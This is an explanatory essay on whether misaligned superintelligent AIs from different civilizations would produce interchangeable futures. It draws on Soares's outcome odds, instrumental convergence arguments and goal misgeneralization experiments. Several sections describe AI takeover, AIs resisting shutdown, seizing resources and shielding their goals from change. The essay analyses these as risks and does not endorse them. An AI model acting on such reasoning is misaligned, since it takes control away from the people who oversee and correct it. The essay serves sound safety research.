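# Whether misaligned AI outcomes converge across independently originating civilizations

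## The claim and the four outcomes it compares

Superintelligent AI is AI that outperforms people by a wide margin at nearly every intellectual task. AI safety researchers study, among other things, whether the builders of such a system could keep control of it and get the results they wanted. Most of their work concerns Earth. But civilizations may also arise on other planets and build their own superintelligent AI, and only some would keep control of it.

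The claim, which appears mostly in forum posts and often as an assumption, is that aligned AIs from independent civilizations would differ as much as their makers' values do, while misaligned AIs would be much alike. Civilizations are independent here if neither descended from the other or influenced it. The reasoning is that an AI that escapes its makers' control ends up with simple goals and gathers resources for them, wherever it started. A runaway AI from Earth would then be nearly interchangeable with one that aliens built. This affects how much humanity would lose in an AI takeover, since aliens or their AI might otherwise have settled the same part of the universe.

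Few people have studied this question directly. In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Buhler (2023) argued that aliens' values affect how much weight humanity should give to avoiding its own destruction, and knew of nobody studying them. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* (2026) still listed the idea that superintelligent AIs and aliens would come to think alike among the assumptions that need better grounding.

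### Four outcomes, two statements

An aligned AI pursues what its makers would want on reflection, meaning after learning more and thinking longer. A misaligned AI takes control of its makers' future and pursues something they would not want on reflection. Humans or aliens could make either kind, so there are four outcomes: aligned human-made AI, misaligned human-made AI, aligned alien-made AI and misaligned alien-made AI.

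Both definitions are relative to the AI's makers, whoever they are. *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden's essay on cooperation between distant civilizations, treats humans, evolved aliens and misaligned AIs as three separate classes of actor. It has no separate class for aligned AIs built by aliens because, as the July 2023 draft explains, these AIs have the same values as the aliens who built them. An AI that faithfully serves a cruel species is therefore aligned, however badly humans would fare under it. An AI also counts as aligned if its makers succeeded by luck. A comment under an essay by Nate Soares, discussed below, describes an alien that wants only to fill the universe with computing hardware. The alien builds an AI that wants to calculate pi and therefore fills the universe with computing hardware. The commenter counts that AI as aligned by accident.

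With these terms the claim becomes two statements:

1. Aligned human-made AI and aligned alien-made AI lead to futures that lie far apart.
2. Misaligned human-made AI and misaligned alien-made AI lead to futures that lie close together.

Either claim could be true without the other. The first would be false if every civilization came to the same moral conclusions after enough reflection, and the second would be false if a misaligned AI kept many of its makers' peculiarities.

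*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* (Riché, 2025) models three cases: humanity settles space with aligned AI, a misaligned AI from Earth settles space, or nobody from Earth does and aliens use the resources instead. The first has a value of one and the second zero. The third has an average value that covers alien successes and alien failures together, which makes the fourth outcome easy to overlook. In a forum exchange, Riché defends a related division that treats humanity and alien civilizations, but not misaligned AIs, as random draws from one population of intelligent civilizations. Yet some members of that population will lose control of their AI. An average over alien civilizations cannot show whether those AIs resemble a misaligned AI from Earth, which is what the second statement is about.

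### Conduct, goals and worth

"Close together" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. The first distinction is between terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, such as energy, matter or its own survival, which it wants because they help it achieve other goals.

*Convergence of conduct* means that AIs of different origin act alike, for example by expanding and gathering resources. The usual argument for it is that resources help with almost any terminal goal. *Convergence of goals* means that AIs of different origin have the same or similar terminal goals. *Convergence of worth* means that the outcomes are about equally good or bad by a stated standard, whatever they contain.

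Two imaginary AIs show how these come apart. The first wants as many paperclips as possible. The second wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible. Both launch probes, take over stars, defend what they hold and convert matter at the greatest speed that physics allows. An astronomer watching from a distance might be unable to tell them apart for a very long time. In the end one region of space contains paperclips and the other contains computers working on pi. (Assume that neither region contains anyone who can feel anything.)

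| Standard of value | A region full of paperclips | A region full of pi computers |
|---|---|---|
| The paperclip AI's | As good as possible | About zero |
| The pi AI's | About zero | As good as possible |
| That of a person who values neither | About zero | About zero |

The two AIs' conduct has converged, but they share no terminal goal, and each would regard the other's success as a nearly total loss. A person who cares about neither paperclips nor pi has no reason to prefer one region to the other, so the outcomes have converged in worth by that person's standard, though not by either AI's.

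Interchangeability therefore requires only convergence of worth, meaning that a misaligned AI from Earth would lead to a future with as much good in it as a misaligned AI from elsewhere would. Convergence of goals would also be sufficient if both AIs had similar resources, but it is a much stronger condition than necessary.

Evidence that AIs of every origin would seize resources supports the view that they would expand, but it doesn't show that their futures would be equally valuable. An aligned AI would also seek energy and matter, since flourishing civilizations need both. All four outcomes could involve the same probes and rate of expansion, and their value would differ because of what each AI did with the matter afterwards.

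The assumption about whether the pi computers feel anything also matters. If they were conscious and suffered, the second region would be far worse than the first by most people's standards, even though neither AI aimed to cause suffering. Two goals that seem equally pointless to an outsider can therefore differ in how bad their side effects are.

### Soares's odds

*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (Soares, 2022) gives the most explicit numbers on these outcomes. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Rob Bensinger developed the essay from a shorter draft and conversations with Soares, and devised many of its categories. He asked Soares to distribute his probability across seven classes of outcome. In the definitions below, "the region" means the part of the universe that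 an Earth-originating civilization could reach before others take it.

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | The future realizes at least 95% of its potential value |
| Weak utopia | More than 5% of the value is lost, but the result is at least as good as a region full of splendid, merely human civilizations |
| Pretty good | Worse than that, but at least as good as a region full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
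| Conscious meh | Worse than "pretty good", no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty region, but short of the next class |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics permits |

Soares then gave odds for four scenarios: (1) humans solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI, (2) humans build a misaligned superintelligent AI, (3) a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and takes over the region, and (4) humans never build superintelligent AI. The next table gives his odds for the first three. Each percentage is a number divided by the total for its scenario, which is 92 for the aligned aliens and 10 for the misaligned AI. The symbol ~0 means a probability above 0% and below 0.5%.

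| Class | Aligned human-made AI | Aligned alien-made AI | Misaligned human-made AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 1 (about 100%) | 1 (1.1%) | ~0 |
| Weak utopia | ~0 | 1 (1.1%) | ~0 |
| Pretty good | ~0 | 40 (43.5%) | ~0 |
| Conscious meh | ~0 | 20 (21.7%) | 1 (10%) |
| Unconscious meh | ~0 | 25 (27.2%) | 9 (90%) |
| Weak dystopia | ~0 | 5 (5.4%) | ~0 |
| Strong dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

These numbers are Soares's informed opinion. He did not derive them from a model, and he calls them "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff." The column for aligned human-made AI is not very informative because, as a reader pointed out in the comments, an AI that does what humans would ideally want produces a good future almost by definition.

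Soares bases all seven classes on his own standard, which he calls cosmopolitan value. It gives weight to strange and non-human minds, and he would welcome a universe that contained many of them. He also insists that this concern for others is a human value, which aliens may or may not share. The aliens in the middle column would presumably rate their own future as a strong utopia, but the column shows how it rates by Soares's standard.

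By that standard, the first statement of the claim clearly holds. Aligned human-made AI almost always gives a strong utopia, and aligned alien-made AI does so about 1% of the time. Soares's explanation is that evolved aliens are more likely than misaligned AIs to care about some of the things humans care about. An agent that cares about these things can produce a great deal of them or of their opposites, while an agent that doesn't mostly produces neither, so its outcomes cluster near the value of an empty region. He guesses that overlap in values helps more than it hurts, but admits that it could make a random alien's future worse than a misaligned AI's.

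The difference between aligned aliens and misaligned AI is less clear-cut than the difference between aligned aliens and aligned humans. About 49% of the alien futures (45 parts in 92) fall into the two "meh" classes, as do almost all the misaligned futures. Soares's case for preferring the aliens rests on the other half, mainly the 43% chance of a "pretty good" result.

### The missing row

Soares gives no odds for misaligned alien-made AI, but we can roughly infer them from his fourth scenario, in which humans never build superintelligent AI. There he puts a 50% chance on evolved aliens taking the region, a 30% chance on a misaligned alien-made AI taking it, and a 20% chance on humans keeping it. The split between the first two roughly matches his "wild" guess that a third of advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If humans keep the region, his odds are 10 : 50 :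 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : ~0, in the same order as the table. His odds for the whole scenario, combining all three possibilities, are 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1 : ~0.

The mixture needs a set of odds for the alien-built AI. Suppose that Soares simply reused those for the misaligned human-made AI. The share of unconscious outcomes then has three parts:

- Humans keep the region: 20% × 5/73 = 1.4%
- Evolved aliens take it: 50% × 25/92 = 13.6%
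- Alien-built misaligned AI takes it: 30% × 9/10 = 27.0%

These add up to 42.0%. The published odds give 14 parts in 33, or 42.4%. The other classes match about as well.

| Class | Humans | Aligned aliens | Alien-built misaligned AI | Sum | Published odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 2.7% | 0.5% | ~0 | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Weak utopia | 13.7% | 0.5% | ~0 | 14.2% | 15.2% |
| Pretty good | 0.5% | 21.7% | ~0 | 22.3% | 21.2% |
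| Conscious meh | 1.4% | 10.9% | 3.0% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Unconscious meh | 1.4% | 13.6% | 27.0% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| Weak dystopia | 0.3% | 2.7% | ~0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Bensinger rounded the published odds to whole numbers, which accounts for the small differences. Dividing the sums by three and rounding gives exactly 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1.

This step is a reconstruction that Soares does not describe himself, but his published odds are fairly hard to explain without it. If he had given the alien-built AI the same odds as the aligned aliens, unconscious outcomes would have come to 23%, far below the published figure. If all the alien-built AI's futures fall into the two "meh" classes, any unconscious share between about 86% and 95% would round to the same published odds. Soares may therefore have used a slightly different figure, but not a very different one.

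Soares therefore assumes the second statement of the claim in his numbers, so they cannot serve as independent evidence for it. They do show how strong the assumption is. If a misaligned AI from Earth and one from an alien planet each have a 90% chance of an unconscious outcome and a 10% chance of a conscious one, and the two chances are independent, both AIs land in the same class 82% of the time. On Soares's view the figure is probably higher, because his doubts about consciousness are mostly doubts about his own theory. He thinks almost no misaligned AIs would be conscious, and if he is wrong about this, he would be wrong about both AIs. For aligned human-made AI and aligned alien-made AI, the corresponding figure is about 1%.

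Outcomes in the same class can still differ a good deal in value, however. "Unconscious meh" runs from the value of an empty region up to just below that of a region full of fairly happy lives. The odds alone don't show where in this range Soares places misaligned AI, but his description of the default outcome as a "valueless wasteland" suggests that he places it near the bottom.

The odds for human-made AI may also not apply to AI made by aliens. Soares expects bad results from AI built with "anything remotely like our current techniques", and his reasons for expecting simple goals concern the way people train AI now. Aliens might use other methods. They might also fail by a smaller margin, building an AI that was misaligned by their standards but still pursued much of what they wanted. The future it created could then be more like one created by an aligned alien AI than one created by a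 misaligned AI from Earth.

### Misaligned values as a wide scatter

Will Aldred gives a different picture of misaligned AI in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Aldred models the values of spacefaring civilizations in stages, starting with every possible set of values being equally likely. Natural selection then favors values associated with genetic fitness, and cultural evolution changes them again in less predictable ways. Civilizations with self-destructive values tend to die out, and those inclined to settle space become more common. The surviving values are a narrower and more predictable set than the initial one.

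Failed alignment partly reverses the effect of selection. A misaligned AI does not share its makers' values, so it lacks some of what selection built into those values. Aldred therefore expects the values of misaligned AIs to lie closer to the uniform spread than those of civilizations that survive selection. If that is right, two misaligned AIs of independent origin would tend to have less in common than two evolved species.

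This directly challenges convergence of goals, but it is hard to make precise because "uniform over all values" depends on how one lists the possible values. If every goal counts equally, however long its description, then goals with long descriptions far outnumber those with short ones, and a typical misaligned AI wants something extremely complicated. Giving more weight to short descriptions makes simple goals common, as Soares expects, but those goals still need not agree. Paperclips and digits of pi are both simple to describe, and an AI that wants one would not value the other.

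Convergence of worth may hold even if misaligned AIs' goals vary widely. Suppose that only a tiny share of all possible goals would lead to anything a human would value or dread. If AIs' goals are scattered across the whole range, nearly all will miss that share, and their futures will all be worth about nothing by human standards. Under this assumption, a wider scatter makes convergence of worth more likely, because a misaligned AI is less likely to have kept something its makers cared about. Aldred's comment and Soares's odds are then compatible, although Aldred describes misaligned AIs as unusually varied and Soares treats them as interchangeable.

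Aldred leaves open whether alignment failures are usually near misses, which keep most of the makers' values but get something wrong, or big misses, which discard most of them. The argument depends on the answer, because near misses by humans and by aliens could lead to futures that differ in worth as much as the aligned ones. A near miss by humans might fill the region with conscious beings whose lives go well or badly in ways that humans care about, while a near miss by aliens would do the same for whatever the aliens cared about.

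## Why AIs with different goals would gather resources in similar ways

AI safety researchers use *instrumental convergence* to mean the idea that agents with very different terminal goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. It is the usual reason for expecting AIs with different goals to behave similarly. Informal arguments and several mathematical models support it, though it has a growing number of critics.

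### The argument step by step

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm unless its designers took great care. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) applies the argument to a robot built to play chess.

The robot chooses the actions it expects will best help it play chess well. Those actions can include changing its own software. A better algorithm would improve every future game, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself. But a careless change could also alter its goal, which would make its whole future go badly by the standard of its current goal. It therefore has reason to study itself, state its goal explicitly and protect that goal from tampering.

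An AI also has reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ever being better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

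A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play if someone switches it off, so it resists being switched off. It also tries to get more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), because these help with almost any task. The same reasoning applies to a robot with almost any other goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument. Some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of terminal goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five: survival, unchanged terminal goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For software, survival may matter less than keeping the same goals. An AI that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops if the other copies still have the same goals.

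Whether an AI that wants more resources would try to settle the universe depends on how much effort that takes. A superintelligent AI without rivals could build a probe that copies itself, and after one successful launch the probe's descendants would continue the expansion, so even resources of marginal value would be worth collecting. Bostrom expects the AI's infrastructure to spread in a rough sphere at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter out of reach.

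This reasoning makes several assumptions. The AI has to plan well enough to see what would help it. Its goal has to extend into the future, since an agent that cares only about the present moment gains nothing by surviving it. It needs technology that makes distant resources easy to obtain, and those resources must not already be taken. A late starter may find nothing left to settle, and Bostrom concedes that the possible presence of other superintelligent agents complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands. This complication matters for a claim about several civilizations in one universe.

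### When an agent would leave a region alone

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of the argument about resources. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its actions may use up resources or produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, and its total utility is the sum of these values. An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all the region's possible final states equally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to examine whether such an agent would leave the region alone.

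Let *u* be the most utility the agent could get from all the other regions without taking anything from this one. Suppose it can extract resources here while using no more than it gains, as a solar panel eventually generates as much energy as went into making it. Suppose these resources would also let it get more than *u* elsewhere. Then every optimal plan takes something from the region. A plan that leaves the region alone gets at most *u* from the others, while a plan that extracts these resources can get more, and the region itself contributes the same utility either way.

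An agent that cares a little about the region still takes resources whenever they bring it more than *u* + Δ elsewhere, where Δ is the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

The paper describes a toy universe in which each region is a string of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and some regions count for more than others. It can burn a bit, destroying it to get one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. Suppose that region H contains two 1s and region K contains two 0s, and that a 1 in K is worth 1. Without touching H, the agent can at best burn one bit in K and flip the other, for a value of 1 in K. If it burns both bits in H, it can flip both bits in K, for a value of 2.

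If the agent places no value on H, it burns both of H's bits. If a 1 in H is worth 0.25, it still burns them, losing 0.5 to gain 1. It leaves them alone only when a 1 in H is worth more than 0.5. If H's bits had been 0s, it would have burned them whenever a 1 in H was worth less than 1. If a 1 in H were worth more than 1, it would have burned K's bits instead and used the energy to turn H's bits into 1s.

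An agent in this model therefore spares a region either because using the region's resources elsewhere would achieve nothing better, or because the agent cares enough about the region's current state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the first reason is implausible for Earth, where each square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Space holds far more energy, but that doesn't protect Earth, because the agent can collect from both. Trade protects the inhabitants only as long as the agent gains more from it than it would from force.

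The theorems are easy to prove, as the paper acknowledges, and the definitions guarantee that spare resources never hurt. The agent is a perfect maximizer that is not part of the universe it acts on. The model is more useful for showing what an exception to resource gathering would require than as evidence about real AIs.

### Why most goals favor more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, compared goals instead of regions. They modeled an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions the agent might have.

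Suppose an agent must choose between two branches and cannot turn back. The left branch leads to a single final state, A, while the right branch lets the agent choose among B, C and D. If the utilities of the four states are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to be the best. The best state is therefore in the right branch with probability 3/4. With *m* final states on the left and *n* on the right, the probability of going right is *n*/(*m* + *n*).

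Counting gives the same result, since the highest utility falls on the right in 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different utilities to the four states. Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. They take any reward function, swap the rewards among the states in every possible way, and see which action is optimal more often. They prove that the action with more options tends to be optimal when its options include a relabeled copy of the other action's options.

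Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Agents that care about their long-run average reward would therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In an environment with the rules of Pac-Man, most reward functions favor staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The paper defines a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals. If utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the left branch is worth 1/2 on average and the right branch 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results from optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

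However, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is an indirect way to achieve most goals.

### Useful to have or worth pursuing

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims that Bostrom joins together: that resources, technology and power would be useful to have, and that pursuing them would be rational. Whether pursuing them is rational also depends on what that would take, the risks and the alternatives. In an example like one Gallow uses, a billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to redesign its own mind first, since that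 would delay the delivery.

Gallow argues that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so the reply that a superintelligence could get resources with few drawbacks assumes knowledge of the AI's desires. The argument for convergence was meant to work without that knowledge.

Gallow then grants that an AI's desires might be drawn at random from all possible desires. In this draw, every possible world has the same expected value for the AI, values above and below that average are equally likely, and how much the AI values one world reveals nothing about how much it values another. In a single choice between two acts with different consequences, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either one. For example, it is as likely to prefer seizing a continent's power grid as sitting still.

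With three or more acts to choose from, the AI is slightly more likely to choose one with predictable consequences. The value of an uncertain act is an average over many worlds, and averages tend to be less extreme than the values of single worlds, so a predictable act is more likely to be the best one (and also the worst). If desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for an act that leads to one world for certain, and 1/2 for an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. In Gallow's example with three acts, the AI chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

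Gallow finds two more tendencies, toward preserving one's desires and toward acts that allow more choices later. He finds no tendency toward survival, intelligence, technology or resources as such. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because an AI cannot foresee what a smarter version of itself would choose.

This is compatible with the figure of 3/4 in the branching case. The agent there chose again after entering the branch, so the result reflects the tendency to favor options that leave more choices later. Gallow disputes that gathering resources is like entering the larger branch. Extra energy usually lets an AI do more, but collecting it takes time and rules out other plans.

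A deeper disagreement is over what an AI can want. Gallow assumes it can care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself, so calculating pi in peace and calculating pi after a conquest are different worlds, each with its own random value. Most formal models leave out desires about the route, and much of the advantage they find in gathering resources comes from that omission. Gallow's assumption is more general, but it may give these desires too much weight for the AIs at issue. An AI that wants only paperclips places no value on how they come about. The older argument still works for goals like this, and how common they are depends on what training produces.

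*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists Nate Sharadin as a skeptic about instrumental convergence arguments in general. Sharadin denies that these arguments give an agent any reason to acquire resources that is independent of its goals. Matter is useful only for achieving some goal, and it doesn't help with every goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom claims only that resources help with a wide range of goals, so one exception does not refute him. But determining how wide that range is requires a way to weigh goals against each other, which rationality alone does not supply.

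### How far an AI would go

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even an AI that pursues power may not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people.

Thorstad also criticizes the counting behind the theorems of Turner and colleagues. If the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large enough network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. In the branching case, splitting A into nine versions gives the left branch nine of the twelve final states, which shifts the 3/4 probability to the left. One could object that a sensible agent would value all nine versions alike, but that would mean the number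 of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

Thorstad also thinks that swapping rewards reveals little about real agents. We can imagine a man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and a counterpart with the two values reversed. But the man learned his values, so this doesn't show that he could easily have become his counterpart. The same might be true of an AI with some capacity for moral learning. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors for research. It refused on moral grounds.

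The objection to counting weakens the theorems more than it weakens the informal argument. A paperclip AI has a reason to acquire a second star because it can turn the star into paperclips, and that reason does not depend on how anyone divides the future into states.

Much of Thorstad's case also concerns whether AIs would take power from humans at all. A misaligned AI has, by definition, already taken control of its makers' future. It is therefore not a random draw from all possible AIs, because its goals and scruples allowed it to seize power at least once. It might still stop there, since an AI could want control of one planet and have no use for other galaxies.

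### A partial defense

Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper with a limited defense of the thesis. In any situation, an agent can bring about certain lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. In the simplest of Tarsney's four definitions, one situation gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose it. A stricter definition requires the new lotteries to extend the old set in every direction. Under that definition, practically every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would choose the more powerful situation, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. The other two definitions allow relabeled outcomes, as Turner's theorems do, and give weaker results.

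Survival fits these definitions fairly well, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and leave every outcome as likely as if it had died. Information fits too, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney considers the link to money, energy and computing power a bit more tenuous, because it assumes that they help with any goal.

Real choices rarely have such a neat form. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which ones random agents tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest prefers the first situation, where its expected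 utility is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which situation random agents tend to choose depends on how common these two types of agent are.

The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would give up a good deal for that. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. A misaligned AI that controls its home planet and has no neighbors within reach is closer to the first case, because nobody opposes it when it settles the next star. Its situation changes when it meets another expanding civilization.

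An AI with an open-ended goal would have a strong reason to expand if it could build probes with few resources and faced no opposition. The critics are right, though, that resource gathering does not follow from rationality alone.

### Goals that give little reason to expand

Bostrom considers an AI with a goal it can fully satisfy, which is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check its count again and again. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million doubt left, and each further round of checks cuts the doubt to a tenth. The next round raises its probability of success by 0.0000009, and later rounds add less and less, but never nothing. If the AI cares about nothing else, it continues forever. If it also considers each round of checking a billionth as bad as success is good, it stops after three. Satisfiable goals therefore lead to unlimited expansion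 only if the AI sees almost no downside to expanding.

Designers could also build an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold of expected utility. That agent need not expand either, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that it could pass the threshold by building a powerful maximizer to pursue its goal.

Even an AI that cares only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy for defenses, and for computers that work out how best to use the planet. Bostrom argues that this would be worthwhile even with steeply diminishing returns, because probes would take few resources to build. From a distance, this AI's expansion might resemble that of a paperclip AI, but the AI with the local goal would lose less by stopping.

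Discounting reduces the value of distant resources more because they take longer to arrive. Suppose launching a probe uses resources worth *c* and brings in resources worth *R* after *T* years, and the AI discounts the future at rate *r* per year. The launch is worthwhile if *R*e^(−*rT*) is greater than *c*. The launch date does not matter, because waiting reduces the present value of the resources used and the resources gained by the same factor. This is why Bostrom denies that a discounting AI would eventually lose interest in expanding further.

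The length of the journey matters to an AI that values later gains less. Even at a discount rate of 10% a year, a star that takes ten years to reach keeps more than a third of its value, so only a very steep rate would confine an AI to its own solar system. But Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. For an AI that discounts at 0.001% a year, a galaxy of 100 billion stars at that distance is worth about as much as 1.4 nearby stars, even if its probes travel at almost the speed of light. At 0.01% a year, the whole galaxy is worth far less than a single nearby atom. An AI might therefore fill its own galaxy and never leave it, even with a discount rate that an economist would consider tiny.

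Such AIs would leave much of the region for others, so they would not be interchangeable with a paperclip AI. They may also be a small part of what an observer would find in space, since whoever expands ends up holding most of the settled territory.

### Similar expansion, different uses

The branching case also shows that similar behavior is weak evidence about AIs' goals. Suppose two AIs of independent origin face the same choice, each with its own randomly drawn utilities. One branch still has a single final state, while the number of final states in the other varies.

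| Final states in the larger branch | One AI chooses the larger branch | Both AIs choose it | Both AIs end in the same final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 56% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 81% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

As the number of options grows, it becomes almost certain that two AIs with different goals will make the same first move but end up in different places. The same is true of matter and energy. The more things an AI could make from a star, the more kinds of AI have a reason to take it, and the less an observer can infer about what they will make.

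The argument also gives a reason to expect the AIs' goals to stay different. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect an AI to protect its terminal goals from change. Gallow also finds this tendency, though he finds none to gather resources. An AI might still adopt a new goal to make its promises credible, or drop part of a goal that takes up too much storage. Otherwise, the goals of a paperclip AI and a pi AI would differ as much after a billion years of expansion as they did at the start.

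All of this applies to aligned AIs too, since their makers' plans would also take energy and matter. Thorstad observes that seeking power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is compatible with a selfless desire to benefit humanity. An aligned AI would have the same general reason to expand, though it might avoid methods its makers object to, for example by leaving inhabited planets alone.

Instrumental convergence therefore makes all four outcomes alike in the same way, so it cannot by itself make misaligned outcomes more alike than aligned ones. If misaligned AIs from different civilizations do lead to more similar futures than aligned AIs do, the reason must be the goals they use the resources to pursue.

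## Whether failed alignment produces simple goals

Nobody can write down or measure what people would want on reflection, so developers train an AI on something they can measure, such as a game score or the approval of human raters. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the AI tries out actions and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. The resulting AI earns high rewards in training, but many different goals would lead to the same behavior in training, and developers can't tell from the training record which of them the AI has learned.

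A proxy goal is one that correlated with the intended goal during training but later diverges from it. A proxy can arise when developers reward something else because the intended goal is too hard to measure. It can also arise when they reward the intended goal, but only in situations where something else always accompanies it.

### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal from correct rewards. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin,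 because it had learned to move right.

They call this *goal misgeneralization*: the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They expect proxies to be common because a proxy is often easier to learn than the intended goal. It may depend on features that the network picks up more readily, or it may give more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

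More varied training helps an agent learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the CoinRun agent by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes an algorithm that automates this by favoring training situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods work only if developers can create situations in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior. Developers can do this easily in CoinRun, but no civilization can rehearse handing its whole future to an AI.

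### Which proxies agents learn

If training tended to produce the same few proxies everywhere, misaligned AIs from different planets might have similar goals. But experiments with small agents suggest that the proxy an agent learns can depend on accidents of training.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned the color and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version. In one test, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Many of these agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, while others preferred the gem.

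The explanation is that computers store images as separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favors either. Agents that relied on green tended to choose the green line later. The channel explained only part of the variation, though, and some agents were very unusual. For example, only one capable agent in a batch of 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

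Even the parts of one agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the character stood at the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through this wall, the actor kept moving it right, past the wall, in all 114 cases.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic study so far. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object and 96 agents to reach two kinds in succession, then offered them every pairing of 24 objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, a single score per object predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

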